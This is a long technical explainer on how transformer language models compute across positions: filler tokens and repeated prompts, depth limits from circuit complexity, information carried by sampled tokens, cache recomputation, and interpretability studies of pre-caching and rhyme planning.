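By late 2025, some models could use filler without any special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to reply with just a number. Every prompt began with ten sample problems and their answers. In some trials, the problem was followed by "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to a chosen number. In others, the prompt repeated the problem several times.

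| Model | Arithmetic, plain | Filler to 100 | 10 copies | Competition, plain | Filler to 300 | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

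The improvements for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be chance. The oldest model that repetition measurably helped was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone noticed it. Repeating the problem was more reliable than adding filler. On the arithmetic problems, ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 68.3%, but filler reduced it to 31.8%.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the effect. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler on the competition problems but didn't supply any, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain prompt. With filler but no explanation of it, the model scored 50.4%. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers as filler.

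Most of the improvement came with short filler. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 reached 49.0% when the filler counted to 30 and 51.5% at 1,000, then fell to 50.2% at 3,000. When it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6%. If the number of layers sets the limit, accuracy with filler should level off like this, but the leveling-off could also mean that the model never learned to use so many positions.

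### Higher scores from the same number of layers

One of Greenblatt's sample expressions shows what a model could do with the extra room:

$$(77-(-56))-\bigl(-65-(((-35\times 23)\,//\,30)\times(-68))\bigr)$$

The sign $//$ means division rounded down. The expression has six operations, and five of them form a chain, because the model needs $-35\times23$ before it can divide by 30, and then it has to multiply and subtract twice. Only $77-(-56)$ can run in parallel with the chain. Each operation contains smaller ones. To multiply 35 by 23, one position can compute $35\times20$ while another computes $35\times3$, and a later layer can add 700 and 105. A single column might have to do these steps in sequence, because it has limited room for intermediate results and a limited set of operations in each layer. Spreading them over several columns leaves more layers for the rest of the chain.

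So filler can help a model with a serial problem without adding serial steps, by freeing layers that were taken up by parallel work. Greenblatt makes the same point and adds that the results could come entirely from better arithmetic, even on problems that people find difficult for other reasons.

The filler has to come after the problem. According to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, filler placed before the problem should do nothing, because those positions can't attend to later tokens.

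Repeating the problem also lets the model represent every word in light of what the problem asks. In the first copy, the model processes the opening words before it reaches the question at the end, but every word in the second copy comes after the complete problem. Extra positions might also let a model try the same calculation several times and use whichever result is clearest. Nobody has yet examined the internal computations of these models to see which of these things they do.

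### Erasing a finished chain

A more direct comparison is to have a model write out its reasoning and then replace the finished chain with filler. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. With filler, the model has only a fixed number of passes in which to find the answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The paper also proves that if a model with its chain scores above the ceiling, no fixed-depth computation could have written that chain, even approximately. The tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the problem.

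The main test uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The model reads a random series of these rearrangements and must name the overall result. A random guess is right 1.67% of the time, and in theory a fixed-depth circuit can do no better once the series is long enough. Four-layer models trained to write the running result after every step solved all series of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced these running results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy dropped to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

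He and colleagues also trained models to answer without a chain, and supplied the correct running result at every position during training. The number of steps a model could follow in a single pass then depended on its layers:

| Layers | Steps followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Longer inputs gave the model more positions but did not raise these figures. This is the best evidence so far that trained models have a limit set by their layers. But the figures are far higher than one step per layer, so the models must be combining several rearrangements at once, and 110 steps in the task take fewer than 110 serial steps in the model.

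Some other failures in these experiments come more from training than from depth. Four-layer models failed completely when He and colleagues trained them to write only some of the running results, even though writing every second result requires just two rearrangements per token and a four-layer model can follow about 30 in a pass. Models without a chain reached only 25% on one long task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly.

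The same caution applies to their tests on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They described the task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler or no chain, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3%. But the models did just as badly on two versions of the task that need no long chain. They evidently hadn't learned to solve any of these problems without a written chain, so the result is little evidence of how many serial steps they can manage.

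Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Much of this loss may occur because a finished chain usually states the answer, so erasing it removes the written result along with the serial work. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on that AIME, the model got 33.3% of the problems right, and the half they kept already contained the answer to 38.3% of them.

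### What the theorems assume

Blank tokens add no serial steps, which follows from the transformer's architecture alone. The claim that some tasks require longer paths needs the theorems and depends on several assumptions.

Most of the TC0 results assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which gives about 20 bits for a million tokens. Actual models use a fixed precision, often 16 bits or fewer. The proofs of what transformers can do also use an idealized form of attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching positions. A softmax can approximate this only up to some text length. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists many other choices that can change such results, including the kind of normalization and how the model represents positions.

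The argument that shuffles need a growing chain depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. If they were the same, a fixed-depth circuit could follow any number of shuffles, and the ceiling in He and colleagues' main test would be 100%. In 2025, theorists were far from proving that the two classes differ. They could not even show that NEXP, a class of vastly harder problems, contains a problem outside TC0 when TC0 allows a separate circuit for each input length.

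Questions of this kind are now less likely to stay open. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P≠NP from the 1970s. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and does not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

Even a proof that the classes differ would not settle what a particular model can do on a particular task, because the classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any one input length, some fixed number of layers is enough to combine the shuffles in pairs, and this number grows slowly with length. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, found the same pattern for chains of lookups, where each result determines where in the text the model looks next. The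 number of layers needed for $k$ lookups grows as $\log k$, so going from a thousand lookups to a million only about doubles it. A model with 100 layers might have enough depth for any chain of lookups that fits in its context.

The limit is much more restrictive for problems without such a shortcut, but nobody has worked out which practical tasks, such as planning a project or finding a flaw in a program, have one.

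### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Greenblatt's test uses capable models but doesn't separate long chains from wide ones. He et al. use tasks with a known structure, but the filler in their tests replaces a chain the model was trained to write, so their results don't show what a model trained with blanks from the start could do.

A decisive experiment would train ordinary transformers of several depths on the 60 rearrangements and on the 60-position dial, which have the same number of possible answers. Each model would get no extra tokens, a growing number of blanks, or an equal number of tokens that it writes itself. The blanks would need direct training on useful intermediate results, as in London and Kanade's parity test, so that a lack of guidance could not explain a failure. If blanks add only parallel capacity, they might help with both tasks at first, but the longest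 series of rearrangements a model can follow would soon stop growing as blanks are added, and would increase further only with more layers. With written tokens, that length would keep growing.

For a large model that is already trained, the experimenter could vary the shape of arithmetic problems instead. Combining eight numbers takes seven operations, but the longest chain of dependent operations is three if the brackets pair the numbers up and seven if they nest one inside another. If both shapes use the same operations and similar numbers, filler should raise the longest chain the model can handle by only a limited amount, no matter how much is added. The experimenter would have to supply the filler, because a model that generates its own dots and commas can pass information back to its first layer through the sequence it produces.

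## How much one sampled token carries and what must be recomputed

A model that can write only dots and commas returns at most one bit to its first layer with each mark. Doubling the number of possible tokens adds one bit, so a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows at most $\log_2|V|$ bits per token. The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues built has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens:

$$\log_2 100{,}352\approx 16.6\text{ bits}$$

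Each of the model's hidden states has 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each, so it holds up to 24,576 bits. Writing one out exactly would take about 1,480 tokens.

Both figures are ceilings. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents the results of their tools as vectors, puts the capacity of $m$ vectors at

$$C=m\,d_{\text{eff}}\log_2 B$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of coordinates and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values in each. The figure of 24,576 assumes that all 1,536 coordinates vary independently and that later layers can tell apart all 65,536 values of each one. If only 200 coordinates varied independently, with 16 distinguishable values each, the state would hold 800 bits. That is still 48 times the ceiling for a token, but how much of it a model can use depends on what its layers have learned to write and read.

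### Entropy of ordinary and reasoning text

A token reaches its ceiling only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Entropy measures how many bits a draw provides on average when some tokens are likelier than others:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The four continuations of "So long and thanks for" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so their entropy is 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits if all four were equally likely, and zero if the model always picked the most likely one.

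*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures entropy on text that models wrote themselves and reports it as a branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. The table adds a figure for text a model only reads, from the ordinary billion-parameter transformer that Tirosh and colleagues trained to compare with LIFT.

| Model and text | Equally likely options per token | Bits per token |
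|---|---|---|
| Billion-parameter transformer, reading ordinary text | 19.8 | 4.3 |
| Base model, writing stories | 4.05 | 2.0 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 2.35 | 1.2 |
| The same model after training on human preferences | 2.17 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, answering science questions | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| The same size of Llama, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 1.23 | 0.30 |

Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which lowers their figures somewhat. For the science questions they also used a setting that favors likely tokens, so those rows aren't directly comparable with the story rows. Even so, a reasoning model's typical token carries far less than the ceiling of about 17 bits.

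Entropy varies widely around this average. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning about AIME problems. Half had an entropy below about 0.015 bits, and only a fifth exceeded about one bit (assuming the paper uses natural logarithms). The highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", after which the reasoning can go in different directions. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions.

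Reinforcement learning seems to preserve this pattern. When Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers, the fifth of positions where it was most uncertain still overlapped by more than 86% with the original model's. But the total entropy can fall a lot. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If those figures also use natural logarithms, the agent ended at about 0.1 bits per token, or about 100 bits of random choice in a thousand tokens.

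### Lost information and lost computation

The earlier tokens remain available after a model samples a new one. In a standard transformer, those tokens and the weights determine every hidden state, including the top one, so sampling doesn't throw away most of what the model knows. The new token adds only the outcome of the draw, which the earlier text leaves open.

A model therefore cannot pick a random number without sampling a token. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with only "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model could still have derived a number from the wording of the prompt, or kept its answers consistent without having a number. The version of Gemini 3 that reasons in text wrote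 down the number 42 but then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, so writing a result down doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

In principle, a single hidden state can contain the whole text so far. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the next-token probabilities. The narrowing to 17 bits therefore happens when the token is sampled, because the full set of probabilities still identifies the text.

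Rounding limits this result. According to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), when a model adds up rounded numbers from left to right, a long enough run of one token produces identical states, so one more repetition no longer changes the prediction. The hidden states then no longer encode the number of repetitions, though the text still contains every token.

The text "35 × 23" determines the product, but a model still has to compute it. Even after the model has done so at one position, the shallow layers at the next position can read only the two numbers, not the product.

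Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave footwear advice for a river bank, then answered that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. They connect this mistake to an experiment by other researchers on Gemma 2 9B, in which the shallow layers at "bank" contained a mixture of both meanings and only deeper layers resolved the word to the river meaning. When the model later processes "ATM", its shallow layers don't have that resolved meaning and may start from the more common association between banks and money. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but their lower layers have the same restriction.

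A model can deal with the restriction by working out the meaning again at later positions, or by writing "river bank", which gives the first layer the result directly. Working it out again takes no extra time, because every layer runs at every position anyway, but it leaves those layers less room for other work. The earlier text still determines the probabilities of continuations that the model did not sample, but the shallow layers would have to work these out again too.

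### Rebuilding a deleted cache

If the text determines the hidden states, software should be able to delete a KV cache and rebuild it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tried this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They removed the cache, recomputed everything, and had each model choose the most likely token at every step. Each model generated the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache. For Gemma 3 4B, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token, while the token's number in the vocabulary fits in three bytes. Apart from rounding, the cached values can be recomputed from that number, the weights and the earlier tokens.

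An ordinary transformer can rebuild its cache in one parallel pass, just as it processes a prompt. Rebuilding a cache made with latent feedback takes several passes. In the replay test by Wang and colleagues, the error after three passes was close to that from rounding alone, and continuing to 32 passes made little difference.

The text and weights determine these states too, since software could recompute them one token at a time. Latent feedback therefore adds no new information, but it can lengthen the chain of computation that anyone reconstructing a state may have to repeat.

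### When a predictable token carries a result

Entropy measures how uncertain a token is given all the computation in the column that produces it, but the first layer at the next position has not done that computation.

Suppose a model has written "35 × 23 =" and its upper layers have computed the answer. If the model gives "805" a probability of 0.99, sampling that token adds about 0.015 bits to what those layers have computed. But the first layer at the next position hasn't done this multiplication. If it treats all 900 three-digit numbers as equally likely, the token gives it almost 10 bits, as well as the result of several layers of computation.

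The experiments on rearranging five objects show how much low-entropy tokens can matter. The input determines each running result, so the tokens that state these results have almost no entropy for a model that has solved the task. Yet when He and colleagues replaced them with filler, accuracy fell from 100% to chance.

In ordinary reasoning, it is harder to tell which tokens carry results that later steps need. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies that shorten reasoning by deleting its more predictable, or lower-entropy, parts. In one test on 50 problems, researchers could delete up to 80% of the low-entropy steps, or 45% of the tokens, without reducing accuracy. Deleting individual low-entropy tokens reduced accuracy sharply. The researchers attributed this to broken grammar, but the loss of intermediate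 results could also explain it. The review finds no agreement on what entropy captures in a chain of thought.

The phrase "a few bits each" therefore accurately describes, or even overstates, the randomness in a chain of thought, but it is misleading as a measure of how much computation the chain passes on. Results that return to the first layer are limited to the full 16.6 bits per token, or about 16,600 bits for a thousand tokens. A model can use those bits for whatever its next steps most need, such as a number, a name or a choice between two plans.

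### Tokens as addresses

The limit also doesn't count the information a token can help the model retrieve from earlier positions. Picking one of 8,192 positions takes 13 bits, so a single token can in principle identify any earlier position in a text of that length. Attention can then retrieve much more than 13 bits from that position, because a large model's cache holds millions of bits per position.

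In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found trained models using a lookup of this kind. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must answer what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. At the end of the question, it forms a reference to the first or second drink. Attention uses this reference as a query to find the matching mark at the earlier position, then fetches the name of the drink.

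Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of stories to separate the reference from the name. In one pair, the correct answer for one story was its second drink, coffee, and for the other its first drink, tea. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The state at those layers must have contained a reference to "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

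In this experiment, the question was part of the prompt. A model could start the same kind of lookup with a token it writes itself, such as a name or the number of an earlier step. In a search, a short phrase like "back to option 2" could give the model access to everything it had cached about that option.

An address is still subject to the rule of access, however. The drink's name reached the last position at around layer 56, so about 24 layers remained to use it. Once the model writes "beer", all 80 layers at the next position can use the word. A short phrase that points to an earlier plan can therefore give the model access to a large memory without extending the chain of hidden computation.

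### Measuring how much work models repeat

We can tell from the architecture that models may have to repeat work, but not how often they do. Models with latent feedback score better, but this is only indirect evidence because their training also took more computation. In a test on artificial sequences, Wang and colleagues found that feedback over the last few tokens made facts established at the beginning of the sequence much easier to detect in the hidden states of the shallow layers. This confirms that feedback supplies something those layers otherwise lack, but it doesn't show how often they need it.

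Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested the missing access more directly. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model must identify John Lennon before it can reach Yoko Ono. In cases where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue. For up to 66% of these failures, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

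This is an upper estimate, because Biran and colleagues could choose the best pair after trying many, and some of the successes may be luck. The repeated layers also give the model more processing, whether or not it had finished the first step too late. In four of the six models, the first answer did appear later on average in the failed cases than in the successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

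Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work through such questions in order. On four-step questions, they could read the final answer from Llama 3 8B's hidden states at layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate answer only at layer 5.6. The model may recall likely answers early and select among them later. Liu and colleagues did not find this reversal on two-step questions, the kind Biran and colleagues used. Still, their result means that finding an answer in a hidden state doesn't show which steps produced it.

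A better measurement would follow one result across many positions. An experimenter could choose results that take several layers to work out, such as the meaning of "bank", find where each first appears, and then block attention from later positions to every earlier state that already contains it. If the result still appeared at those later positions, that would show the model can recompute it from the text.

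However, blocking might trigger a fallback that the model doesn't normally use. The experimenter would therefore also leave the cached result in place and remove only the copy that the lower layers produce at the later position. If the model's predictions got worse, the model was relying on that copy.

The experimenter could estimate how many layers this recomputation takes by inserting the finished result at the first layer of later positions and counting how many layers sooner the next step appears. Choosing the layers on one set of texts and testing on another would avoid picking the best pair after seeing the results, and inserting a result from an unrelated text would control for the disturbance caused by the insertion itself. The number of layers saved, averaged over many kinds of results in ordinary text, would indicate how much of a model's depth goes into repeating earlier computation.

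## Whether models prepare at one position what later positions need

A model can spread a long computation over many positions only if the early ones produce results that later ones can use. But pretraining scores each position only on its prediction of the next token, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to do work at one position that helps only at a later one.

### How a later error changes earlier computation

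The training error for a text is the sum of the errors at all its positions, and attention connects those positions. Suppose a poem ends in "rabbit" and the model gave that word a low probability. Training works backward from this error and calculates how a small change in each number inside the model would have reduced it. These quantities are the gradients. Since attention weights each earlier value $v_i$ by $\alpha_{t,i}$ in the sum $a_t$, the error $\ell_t$ sends each value a share of its signal:

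$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial a_t}\cdot\alpha_{t,i}$$

If the layer put a weight of 0.3 on the end of the previous line, the value at that position directly receives 30% of the signal at $a_t$. The model computed that value from a hidden state, so the signal continues into that state and the layers below it. Training then adjusts those layers to produce something more useful for predicting "rabbit". The keys also receive a signal, which makes useful positions easier for attention to find.

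The rule of access limits which layers this signal can reach. In the three-layer grid, an error at position 4 can change how the model computes $h_1^2$, because layer 3 reads that state, but not how it computes $h_1^3$ from the states below, because no later layer reads the result. The top layer of an ordinary transformer therefore gets no training signal to prepare anything for later positions. The signal doesn't pass through the tokens either, because they come from existing text.

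Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two kinds of signal by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The sum over $i$ alone improves each position's own prediction, while the sum over $i<j$ improves predictions at later positions. The copies are actually all the same, so training adds the two sums together. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that both signals also pass through the same hidden state vector, which has to serve both purposes.

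The computation at an early position has no access to later tokens, so the model can only learn to prepare information there that is useful on average across the ways similar texts continue.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers had already found that a model's hidden states contain information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, a model computes some information because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same results happen to be useful at later positions. For example, working out that a sentence has a plural subject helps predict the verb that comes next, and may help predict another verb ten words later.

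To tell these apart, they trained models without the sum over $i<j$, which they call myopic training. The model can still learn to use earlier hidden states at later positions, but prediction errors at those positions no longer affect how it learns to compute the earlier states. If ordinary training gives better predictions than myopic training, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

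They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer model reads a random number $x_n$ and a flag. When the flag is off, the correct output is just $x_n$. When it is on, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A model can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. If it hasn't prepared the sines, it has to compute all ten in a single layer. Ordinary training led models to prepare them even when the flag was on at only 1% of positions, so that any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

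On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there was little earlier text to read, and worse after that. Preparing for later tokens barely worsened the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. When Wu and colleagues trained another model to predict only the next token while reading the ordinary model's stored states, its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size.

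Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models, an open family, with and without the signals from later positions. Myopic training hurt larger models more, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest they tried. The true effect could be larger, because the models started from ordinary checkpoints and may have kept some pre-caching they had already learned. All of these models are small by current standards.

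Wu and colleagues also studied multiplication, and their results suggest that myopic models cannot use filler tokens. This makes sense because a filler position has nothing interesting to predict, so training does little to make the model compute anything useful there unless errors at later positions also contribute to the training signal at that position.

### A third source of useful states

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), a follow-up, found a much larger gap. Tiny models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The data and model sizes differ from those of the GPT-2 experiment, but some of the difference in results probably comes from where the researchers cut the gradients. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the matrices that turn an earlier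 hidden state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well, so their myopic models had much less opportunity to learn what to pass on.

The myopic models represented parts of speech and simple grammar about as well as the ordinary ones. But they could not learn a task with two dependent steps, in which a model reads random tokens and must then name the one that most often came after "A". An ordinary two-layer model can use its first layer to mark each token that follows an "A" and its second to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help the model predict anything while it is still reading random tokens, so only errors at later positions can train it to make them, and the myopic models lacked that signal.

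Rofin and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information useful at later positions without either pre-caching or breadcrumbs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns an operation because that operation helps at position 50, it will also carry it out at position 10, where the result may not help predict the next token.

They measured all three influences in a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The model represented these squares anyway, though less accurately than the others. The signal from the next move had no measurable effect on how it learned to represent them. Pre-caching contributed a little, and sharing weights between positions contributed more.

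If pre-caching explained why future tokens are readable in a model's hidden states, the features that mainly affect later predictions should overlap with the directions that best reveal the next few tokens in advance. Rofin and colleagues compared the two in Gemma 2 2B and found that these features overlapped less with those directions than other features did. This again favors breadcrumbs, and it complicates using a readable future word as evidence that a model plans.

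### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Rhyming poetry offers a more specific test, because a line has to end on a suitable word and the words before it have to lead there. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming lines. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the model's internal activity down into features, each of which responds to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

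When they then suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead and reworded the rest to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both words there and added a feature for "green", the model became likely to end on "green". The same change at any other position had no effect on the last word.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about gray clouds and rain, for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green". The 70% measures how reliably the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because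 the model doesn't always plan.

"Rabbit" barely helps predict the line's first word, "His", so its presence at the line break looks more like pre-caching than breadcrumbs. But the shared weights could also produce it, because a model that has learned to find rhymes at the end of a line may run the same operation earlier.

### The same test in other models

Later studies disagree about how common this is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The model replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the analysis found no evidence that it had planned the rhyme. The model seemed to combine cues from sound and topic only when it reached the last word.

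Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word later (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words in between to lead up to that word (backward planning). Reading the future word from a hidden state isn't enough to show either. For example, when a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, its next few tokens are easy to predict, but it doesn't need a plan.

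Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the smallest two always wrote "a". When Hanna and Ameisen removed the features for the planned noun, the models became less likely to write "an". When they amplified those features in cases the models had gotten wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. So the mid-sized models had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism.

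Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words in between didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. The models mostly began the second line without preparing for its ending. Near the end, they retrieved the sound they had to match, which takes only a stored fact about the first line.

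Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over lines that end in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single position at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in all the models, and often the words leading up to it. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward the sound in "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

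To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the line came from a poem. In most models, lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines led to the original one.

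Both groups tested Qwen3, so the choice of model doesn't explain why they disagree about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model filled in the last word, which may have hidden a modest effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues' vector, on the other hand, comes from averaging many lines that end like "night", so it probably contains typical subjects of such lines, such as light and darkness, along with the sound. It may therefore have changed the topic of the second line, and a line about light would suggest "night" even if the model hadn't planned its ending.

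The line break seems to matter only in some models. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from hidden states at the line break and at the first position after it. In Gemma 3, the classifiers did better at the line break, by a margin that grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Classifiers can show only that the hidden states contain information about the rhyme, but the steering experiments confirm that Gemma 3 27B uses it.

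These studies suggest that storing a rhyme is common, even in small models. The evidence that the stored rhyme shapes a whole line is strong only for Claude 3.5 Haiku and is disputed for open models. The open models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how far ahead the best current models plan.

Pretraining rewards some backward planning even without a signal from later errors. The person who wrote "an accountant" had the noun in mind before writing the article, so guessing the noun helps a model predict the next token, "an". But the reward is small because, as Hanna and Ameisen note, if a model in training fails to predict "an", the text supplies it anyway and the model can still go on to "accountant". They suggest that reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan, because there a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

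### When the first step finishes too late

A stored result helps only if it is ready in time for the layers that use it. Biran and colleagues showed what happens when it is late, using two-step questions such as the one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They started from 82,020 such questions and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut. For instance, they dropped the question if the model still output "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song or the word "performer".

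The model handled the remaining questions in a regular sequence. At the word "Imagine", the early layers identify John Lennon. Attention carries information about him to the last word of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers, and later layers retrieve Yoko Ono. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed.

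The table gives the share of failures that Biran and colleagues could repair by copying a state from a later layer back to an earlier one, for each model at two positions in the prompt.

| Model | Copied back at "Imagine" | Copied back at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
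| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

This is direct evidence that the restriction limits which questions the model can answer. The researchers left the weights unchanged and added no outside information, since the copied state came from the model's own processing of the same question. They added only a path from a deep layer to a shallow one, which the architecture lacks. With it, the model could answer questions that it had got wrong even though it had learned both facts. The likely reason is that the model stores many of its facts in particular layers. If it identifies Lennon only after passing the layers that could look up his spouse, it can no longer use them to retrieve the answer.

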